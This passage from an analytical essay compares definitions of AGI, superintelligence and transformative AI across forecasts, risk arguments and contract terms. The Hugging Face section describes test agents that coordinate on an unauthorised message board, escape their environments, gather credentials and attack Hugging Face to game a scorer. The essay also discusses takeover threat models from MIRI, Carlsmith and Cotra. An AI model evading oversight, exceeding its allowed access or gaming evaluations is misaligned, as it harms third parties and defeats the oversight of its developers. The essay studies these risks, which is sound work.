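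One wording defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other defined full automation of labour as achieved when, for every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both wordings included instructions to ignore work that needs a human by its nature, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

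The gap had already appeared in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour within 122 years, far later than their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
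| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates come from averaging the respondents' forecasts and don't represent the view of a typical respondent. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the question about occupations. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. If half the respondents were sure that HLMI would exist by 2040 and the other half were sure it wouldn't exist this century, the average would reach 50 per cent by 2040, even though no respondent thought the probability was 50 per cent.

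The order of the dates is odder than their distance. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and do not know what caused it, but they offer several possible explanations:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption".
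- The question about occupations came after others about lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
- Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have answered about adoption, despite the instruction.

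Disruption alone is a weak explanation for the 69-year gap, because respondents would have to expect a very long or very likely collapse of science. The mistake about adoption is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, describes the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question excluded deployment.

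The wording of a question can also change the forecast date for the same event. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would be 50 per cent likely, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied that HLMI would reach 50 per cent likelihood in 34 years.

Even the abbreviation HLMI has had several meanings. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, it stood for "human-level machine intelligence" and required machines to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A 2012 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required only that machines do most professions at the level of a typical human, and its respondents gave even odds of that by 2040. The 2016 survey's date of 2061 was for a harder question,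 so the later date does not show that experts had lost confidence in AI.

### Changing the event and keeping the respondents

Comparing different surveys does not separate the effect of the definition from the effect of who answered. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoids this problem because the same people forecast when AI could do 50, 90 and 99 per cent of paid human tasks. For 90 and 99 per cent, respondents gave separate dates for a collection of narrow systems and for one broadly capable system. The table shows the median number of years until a 50 per cent chance of reaching each level, based on 164 completed responses.

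| Share of paid tasks | Collection of narrow systems | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

Raising the share of tasks from half to 99 per cent moved the forecast date from 2028 to 2068. Requiring a single general system to do the tasks added seven or eight years at the 90 per cent level. At the 99 per cent level it added nothing, though it added six years when the researchers combined the full curves. The respondents' forecasts therefore depended far more on the last tasks than on whether one machine did them all. Someone who uses "transformative AI" to mean half of all work could forecast it forty years earlier than someone who means nearly all work, even if they agree about the technology.

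Forecasts based on revenue also depend on the threshold chosen for AGI. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. On that trend, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But the group could not say what level of revenue would count as AGI. Revenue would pass $1 trillion in the autumn of 2028 and $10 trillion in 2030, so each tenfold increase in the threshold delays the forecast date of AGI by about 20 months.

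### The forecasts of November 2026

The survey's dates now look distant compared with those of prominent forecasters, several of whom shortened their timelines in late 2026. These forecasters were not all predicting the same thing either.

The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think the Superhuman AI Researcher is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that the Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

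Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration that large by November. Simple extrapolations now put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When restricted to cases that match METR's figure, the model gives a median of February 2027.

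This evidence bears most directly on AI research. To reach a date for AI that beats experts at everything, a forecaster also has to assume that automated researchers would soon overcome AI's remaining weaknesses. Lambert (2026) doubts this assumption in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on many chips, which would make experiments much easier, but does not expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature.

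In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel calls the 2030 event superintelligence in the essay's subtitle, but under the stricter definition, which requires AI to greatly exceed human performance, a system that only equals the best expert in each field is a very demanding form of AGI.

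*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for "superhuman AI" from 2031 to about 2028. "Superhuman AI" could refer to any of the events above.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, discussing the same event: an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date of 2040 seems to belong to a different debate because it is for full automation.

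| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | "Superhuman AI" | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
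| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion giving AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion giving AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by 30 percentage points or more on the event they both forecast, which both regard as a modest difference given what is at stake. Comparing Kokotajlo's 2027 with Erdil's 2040 would instead suggest that they are 13 years apart. Erdil's two forecasts are compatible because a median of 2040 leaves a 50 per cent chance of earlier dates, and because full automation, in the ordinary sense, includes physical work that an AI could be slow to take over even after it surpassed every expert at desk work.

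Forecasters still disagree when they are predicting the same event. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, while Lifland and colleagues put it above 50 per cent. The RAND review found central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power. It concludes that different definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement in the field, but that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

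Conditions attached to a forecast matter as well. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 60 per cent likely in 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and that there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall probability is 70 per cent of 60 per cent, or 42 per cent. The forecaster could truthfully say that the event is likely if nobody slows AI down, and also that it is unlikely overall.

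### Which forecasts must agree

A forecaster who knows how two categories relate can check one probability against another. If every superintelligence is an AGI, the probability of superintelligence by any date can't exceed the probability of AGI by that date. Someone who gives AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2030 and superintelligence a 50 per cent chance has therefore made a mistake. For the same reason, the median date for superintelligence can't be earlier than the median date for AGI.

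The rule holds if AGI means matching a typical human on most cognitive tasks, but it can fail under stricter definitions. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a few gaps, while the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues requires all ten abilities, so a superintelligence with poor hearing could fail their test for AGI. HLMI is stricter still, because a superintelligence would not qualify if it had no robots or cost more than the workers it outperformed. A forecaster could therefore expect superintelligence before HLMI without contradiction, even though "high-level" sounds less demanding.

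Users of the forecasting site Metaculus forecast when a single system will meet published criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI. As originally worded, the weak criteria included a conversation test, a good score in the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The strong criteria included a longer conversation test, broad factual knowledge, programming, and assembling a model car with a robot body. Any system that counts as strong AGI should also count as weak AGI, but this rule is hard to preserve in a practical test. The strong list left out the Atari game, so in principle a system could meet the strong criteria before the weak ones. According to the RAND review, forecasts based on criteria like these have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics.

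One broad system that can do 90 per cent of tasks would also count as AI systems collectively doing them, so its date can't be earlier than the collective one. Survey averages can break this rule even if no respondent does. In the 2018 survey, the medians follow the rule but the means don't, at 61 years for the broad system and 65 for the collection of narrow ones. One possible cause is that the researchers discarded answers that amounted to "never", eight for the broad system and six for the narrow ones, which would lower the broad system's mean more.

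Transformative AI has no fixed place relative to AGI, so no such rule applies. Its probability by a given date has two parts:

P(T) = P(A) × P(T given A) + P(not A) × P(T given not A)

The definition of transformative AI can change a forecast even when the forecaster's beliefs about the technology stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. If AI must already have caused a great transition to count as transformative, the forecaster might expect this to have happened by then in a quarter of the cases with AGI and a twentieth of those without, which gives 15 + 2, or 17 per cent. If AI only has to be capable of causing the transition, the forecaster might say nine-tenths and a quarter, which gives 54 + 10, or 64 per cent. Transformative AI is then much less likely than AGI under the first definition and slightly more likely under the second.

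The formula is still useful for finding some errors in forecasts. Anyone who thinks that AGI would certainly be capable of causing a transition, and that this capability is enough to count as transformative AI, can't consistently give transformative AI a lower probability than AGI.

### The interval between AGI and superintelligence

Forecasts of superintelligence often consist of a date for AGI plus an interval. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 30 per cent by 2028, 50 per cent by 2029, 70 per cent by 2030 and 80 per cent by 2031, and thinks that if it hasn't arrived by then, it won't arrive until after 2050. The table shows the resulting forecast for superintelligence if it always follows AGI by the interval in the left-hand column.

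| Interval after AGI | Chance of superintelligence by end of 2030 | Year the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2029 |
| 1 year | 50% | 2030 |
| 3 years | 10% | 2032 |
| 10 years | 0% | 2039 |
| Even odds of 1 year or 10 years | 25% | 2038 |

Two people with identical views about AGI can therefore put the probability of superintelligence by 2030 anywhere from zero to 70 per cent. The last row shows why it is risky to add an average interval to a median date. The average of one and ten years is five and a half, so this method would give 2034 or 2035. But the cases with a one-year interval contribute at most 40 percentage points (half of 80), so the probability of superintelligence can't reach 50 per cent until the ten-year cases begin to add to it.

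Published estimates of the interval before superintelligence also vary widely. Müller and Bostrom's respondents in 2012 expected superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in a single year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July. At 65 per cent, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, so a slower pace delays its start and makes it longer.

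The group's model of December 2025 gave a longer interval, with automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The Japanese technology journalist 一色 reported these dates in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"). But the 2031 date was for the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AI could reach that point and still be unable to do other work, such as running a shop. If AGI in the broader sense arrived in 2033, the interval between AGI and superintelligence would be about one year instead of three.

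The interval between AGI and superintelligence depends on the definition of AGI as well as on the speed of progress. If an AI matches typical adults on most cognitive tasks in 2027, matches experts on nearly all of them in 2031 and becomes a superintelligence in 2032, the interval is five years by the looser definition and one year by METR's expert-level definition. Someone who hears that superintelligence will follow AGI "within a year" needs to know which definition of AGI the speaker is using to judge how soon that is.

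### Karnofsky's 10 per cent, ten years on

In May 2016, Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. He called this view moderately robust and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would find a chance of at least 1 per cent. The forecast used the longer definition, which AI can meet by doing science, by doing most of the world's work, or through a technology such as surveillance.

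Karnofsky's argument relied partly on how the categories relate. Müller and Bostrom surveyed leading AI researchers, whose median date for a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2024 and whose mean was 2034. Karnofsky regarded HLMI as mostly a more restrictive category than transformative AI, so the survey suggested that transformative AI was at least as likely by those dates. But he put little weight on surveys, because respondents seemed to answer without much thought and might be unusually enthusiastic about AI, or might not have allowed for the growth in the field's funding and workforce.

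Karnofsky put more weight on long discussions with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and others listed the main unsolved problems in AI and found that the list was not clearly very long and that many of the problems might share solutions. Karnofsky thought deep learning plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough, but warned against relying too heavily on the three researchers' views because they were personal friends and early in their careers.

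Later developments have supported that reasoning. A year later, researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and one general approach now produces systems that write software, prove theorems and control simulated robots. Karnofsky's low figure also looks more accurate than many specialists' more detailed forecasts. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave AI even odds of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, and of wiring a new house within 17. When they named a job likely to be among the last automated, they chose computing and mathematics more often than any other field. Three years later, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours according to Patel.

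Shorter-term forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most, but AI experts and Todd also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

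Karnofsky's estimate of "at least 10 per cent" no longer looks high. Nearly half of the 20 years remain, and several forecasters now expect AI to surpass human experts at almost everything well before the period ends. This doesn't prove him right, since the estimate is compatible with the event happening or not happening, and AI had not met the condition about most of the world's work by December 2026.

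The forecast period ends in May 2036, and whether transformative AI has arrived by then may depend on which definition is used. If AI can do most of the work people did in 2016, at a cost similar to employing them, it meets Karnofsky's longer definition, even if factories, hospitals and governments have barely begun to reorganise. The short definition requires AI to bring about a great transition, so the same evidence could leave the question open for decades.

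## How the choice of term changes arguments about risk

Forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive help people prepare for danger only if the danger arrives at about the same time. These categories often appear in the main arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the premises depend on more specific properties: breadth, superhuman performance, wide deployment, and autonomy (the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without people directing each step). A risk that requires only one of these properties could arrive years before a risk that requires all four.

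### Takeover by misaligned AI

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from the ones people want it to have. The classic reason to fear that such an AI would seize power is Nick Bostrom's 2012 instrumental convergence thesis, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. According to the thesis, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an AI trying to cure cancer and an AI trying to win at chess could both use more computers, and neither can succeed after someone switches it off.

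Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* makes a similar case from three main premises:

- AI will not stop at the human level. It will probably soon surpass people in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones.
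- It will pursue goals persistently, because nothing else can finish a long project in a world full of obstacles.
- Its goals will be wrong, because developers have no reliable way to put a chosen goal into a neural network or to check that it is there.

Stockfish meets the condition about persistence. It never goes easy on an opponent, and it changes its plan whenever something blocks it, but it can only play chess. MIRI's argument therefore requires breadth, superhuman performance and autonomy together, but not wide deployment, since a superintelligence might escape from the laboratory that built it. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. A Lawfare review of the book objects that the thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and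 what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

Carlsmith (2021) sets a lower bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. Developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power (such as science, military strategy or persuasion), makes and carries out plans, and understands what it would gain from power over people.
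2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy it.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This will continue until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

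The probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying all six probabilities gives the overall risk. If each were 60 per cent, the overall risk would be just under 5 per cent. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5 per cent in 2021 and more than 10 per cent a year later.

The AI in Carlsmith's argument has to be superhuman only at "some" tasks, so it might not be an AGI by a demanding definition, let alone a superintelligence. But Carlsmith concedes that the broader worry about creating agents smarter than people may require AI to take over more of human thought than his argument assumes.

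The category also affects how large the risk sounds. Suppose a forecaster gives the kind of AI Carlsmith describes an 80 per cent chance of existing by 2070, and an even chance of becoming superintelligent if it does exist. Suppose they also put the chance of it taking over at 18 per cent if it becomes superintelligent and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The forecaster can truthfully put the risk at 10 per cent if developers build such AI, 18 per cent if developers build superintelligence, or 8 per cent overall. But such differences can't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and MIRI, who also disagree about the technology.

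Thorstad objects to the motive that takeover arguments assume. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Instrumental convergence supports a takeover argument only if it means that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them. An AI could also be misaligned but harmless, for example if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

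Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, what it would do as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up trials, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about behaviour because, as MIRI points out, an AI can answer an ethics test correctly without having human values. The distinction between wanting some power and wanting all of it is a stronger objection, and replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" in the argument doesn't answer it.

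### Misuse for biological or cyber attack

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is that it would give people great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not it ever escaped control. People who find a rogue AI implausible may therefore dismiss the risk too quickly. Alignment in the sense of obedience doesn't reduce this danger, because an obedient AI would also obey an attacker.

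Nielsen writes about superintelligence, but the argument also applies to much weaker systems. The AI needs little autonomy because the attacker supplies the goal, and it doesn't need wide deployment because one user is enough. It also doesn't need to be superhuman. Someone trying to make a pathogen may lack only a few pieces of expert knowledge, which an AI as good as an ordinary specialist could supply.

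A cyber attack would be worse if many autonomous agents carried it out. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, warning that malicious people will deliberately deploy swarms of agents. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) names utilities, hospitals, financial firms and communications systems as possible victims. But defenders can use the same hacking skill to find flaws first, and a software company can distribute a fix overnight. A vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute, so a modest improvement in biological skill could be more dangerous than a larger one in hacking.

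### Concentration of power

AI could also help a few people dominate everyone else. Aguirre (2025) warns in *Keep the Future Human* that a handful of companies could absorb much of economic and social life into their AI systems, and then take over governments or fall under government control. Aguirre notes that many such risks would remain even if developers solved alignment. For example, a ruler who wants to use AI to stay in power needs it to be obedient.

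Rulers depend on other people. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fight, as Gubrud observed in 1997, and officials can leak plans or resign. Surveillance has needed people too. If one police officer can monitor the messages of 50 people, watching a country of 50 million takes a million officers, any of whom might sympathise with the opposition. An AI that only had to read messages and flag dissent could replace most of these officers without being general or better than a good officer. But it would need access to almost everyone's communications, so this risk depends heavily on how the AI is deployed.

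Replacing soldiers and police on the street is harder because it requires many capable robots. A ruler who wanted to do without the population entirely would also need AI to run farms, factories and power stations. More complete domination requires AI with a wider range of abilities, but even the extreme version doesn't require superhuman performance.

### Gradual loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI seeking power. They make six claims:

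1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
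5. Failures spread. A company that gains wealth by replacing workers can spend it on changing the law and public opinion.
6. If the failures accumulate, people may eventually be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. People therefore receive most of the income through work and shape much of what the economy produces through their spending. If AI did their jobs, that income would go to whoever owned the AI, unless governments redistributed it. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people might stay comfortable for a long time, with rising incomes, even as their share of wealth and decision-making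 shrank.

This argument requires AI that has broad abilities, is very widely deployed and makes many decisions itself. The AI only has to be better value than a person, which a mediocre system can be if it is cheap enough. The argument best fits AGI, in the sense of a machine that can replace workers, and the social change part of the definition of transformative AI. No single event marks the danger, so someone waiting for superintelligence could miss it.

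The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people's political influence depends on their work. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly don't work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, and that no one has seen a society that doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI keeps advancing while human institutions deteriorate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies the same assumption throughout this family of scenarios. Serious economic or political breakdown might instead interrupt the supply of chips and electricity that AI needs.

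### Comparing the arguments with the Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues also assigned risks to the levels of their grid. The table compares the level at which they expected each risk, or its nearest equivalent, with what the arguments require.

| Argument | Breadth | Superhuman performance | Autonomy | Wide deployment | Level in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (MIRI) | Yes | Yes, in everything | Yes | No | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |
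| Takeover (Carlsmith) | Some | Yes, at some tasks that confer power | Yes | Some | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |
| Biological or cyber attack | No | No | No | No | Narrow AI, and general AI below Expert |
| Concentration of power | Some for surveillance, much more for total control | No | Some | Yes | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |
| Gradual loss of influence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Expert AGI, for mass loss of jobs |

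Morris and colleagues still seem right about misuse. They expected the risks below Expert AGI, including those from narrow systems, to come mostly from what people do with AI. But they placed concentration of power at too high a level of capability. Surveillance doesn't require AI that beats 99 per cent of skilled adults at most tasks, and a company or government can gain power from weaker systems if it controls enough of them.

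"Levels of AGI" places misalignment at the top two levels of its scale, because an AI better than its operators at many things might deceive them. It lists fully autonomous assistants as "not yet unlocked", and assumes that such an assistant would behave as intended without constant supervision and know when to consult people. By 2026 companies were already running agents for hours at a time, although no system had clearly reached even Competent AGI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to.

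Morris and colleagues called these levels likely rather than certain. They also warned that uneven abilities could allow more autonomy on particular tasks, and that an AI might become good at chemical engineering before it was good at ethical reasoning. A system's level depends on its minimum performance across most tasks, but the harm it can do often depends on its best skills. An AI that is excellent at hacking but poor at most other tasks would have a low level and might still be dangerous.

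### Does danger require one general agent?

Most of the takeover literature imagines a single powerful agent. Eric Drexler proposed an alternative in 2019, "comprehensive AI services". As Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Distributional AGI Safety*, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to its task, than from one agent. A drug company might use one service to search the literature, another to design molecules and another to plan trials. Together the services could outperform any human team, although none would have a goal beyond its current job.

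If Drexler is right, people could have superhuman AI in every field without the persistent goals that takeover arguments require. Misuse, concentration of power and gradual loss of human influence would still be possible. Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He recommends a policy similar to Drexler's idea, in which people combine powerful tools under human oversight instead of building such systems.

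The main objection is that developers have reasons to build agents anyway. Carlsmith discusses three: agents are useful, the available techniques may favour them, and planning may emerge as a by-product of making AI more sophisticated. A company whose staff pass work from one service to the next will be slower than a rival whose AI manages the whole project. MIRI adds that reliably completing a long project is almost the same as pursuing a goal. The spread of agents by 2026 suggests that these incentives are strong, so Drexler's proposal now looks better as a design people could choose than as a forecast.

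Tomašev and colleagues accept that the parts may be agents. In their "patchwork AGI", general ability first appears in a network of agents that are not individually general. For instance, one agent could assign the work for a financial report and assemble the results, while others found company filings, extracted the figures and analysed the trends. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to buy cheaper specialists and connect them. A better program for assigning tasks might then suddenly raise the whole network's ability. Evaluators would miss this kind of AGI if they only tested each agent separately.

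The idea has several difficulties:

- **Recognition:** Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve, across enough kinds of thinking. Any good team passes the first half of that test, so much depends on how many kinds are "enough".
- **Human help:** People may supply missing skills, and a network with people in it can easily be general. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it, in a weaker sense, if the AIs set the objectives and gave people only narrow tasks.
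- **Cost:** If general models become cheap, businesses have less need of specialists. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may still cost slightly less, but a small saving might not justify the trouble of connecting them.

They also argue that a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can inspect transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. They propose controlled markets in which every agent has a registered owner, forfeits a deposit if it behaves badly, and stops trading if activity becomes erratic. But they acknowledge that agents may collude, that responsibility for harm may be hard to trace, and that human checkers may not keep up. Their proposal also depends on agents using channels regulators can see.

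### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used fewer safeguards than in its public products and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

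The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

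The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. OpenAI says the agents achieved far more by pooling their efforts than any one of them might have alone. But they also obstructed one another and sometimes adopted other agents' goals too readily. METR's account is also limited, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked a small part of the records, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

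OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), where Cotra feels that it is more than halfway from the simpler cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. They might then recruit newer models and gain control of the company as it handed over more of its work to AI. A takeover could start this way in one laboratory, but the agents could seize military power only after governments and armed forces had come to depend on AI.

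Others consider the incident less significant. The Foundation for American Innovation calls it a "normal accident" of the kind complex technology inevitably produces, and compares it to a student's program that spread out of control in 1988 and disabled about 6,000 computers. That accident led to the first emergency response team for computer security. An article in Lawfare accepts that the incident was real but says OpenAI used it to advertise the power of its models. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited.

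The incident supports part of the takeover argument. Some agents gathered passwords and access that could be useful for many purposes, much as Bostrom's thesis predicts, and several joined the attack after noting that it was outside their assigned task. That makes Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o less reassuring. But the agents were pursuing a test score, and METR did not report any attempt to disempower humanity, so Thorstad's distinction between ordinary and catastrophic power-seeking still holds.

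Nobody could have predicted the break-in from any of the three main categories. The agents were far from superintelligent, nobody had shown that they met a demanding definition of AGI, and the attack didn't transform society. Carlsmith's combination of planning and great skill in a few powerful fields comes closer. So does patchwork AGI, since the group achieved more than its members could have alone and OpenAI was slow to notice. But Tomašev and colleagues mostly described specialists with complementary skills, whereas these agents ran on a few similar models and largely pursued the same goal.

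A threshold based only on hacking skill would have identified the relevant ability. OpenAI's safety framework has such a threshold, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts thought the incident put the company's models at the "critical" level. However, they reached that conclusion after the attack, and measuring hacking skill would not have shown that the agents would cooperate or what goals they would pursue. Even Cotra, who studies these risks professionally, had misjudged the scale, the communication and the motive before seeing the evidence.

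The agents' earlier behaviour was a more specific warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

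## How the choice of term changes policy

OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to resume those tests. A law that required permission would have to specify which systems it covered, and officials would need to recognise such a system before it did any harm. Companies face the same problem when a contract depends on the arrival of AGI, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did for almost seven years.

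### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI. At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the non-profit's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The exclusion was supposed to keep AGI out of an investor's hands, but it also let OpenAI's side make a declaration that it would gain from.

A later agreement seems to have limited that power. In his history of the clause, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a report in The Information that the companies agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test measured potential impact rather than generality, so a true AGI that cost too much to run would have failed it. It also protected Microsoft, which could not lose its rights until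 OpenAI could pay it in full.

| Terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence does not cover the AGI |
| 2023, as reported | Test of ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft loses its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods |
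| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

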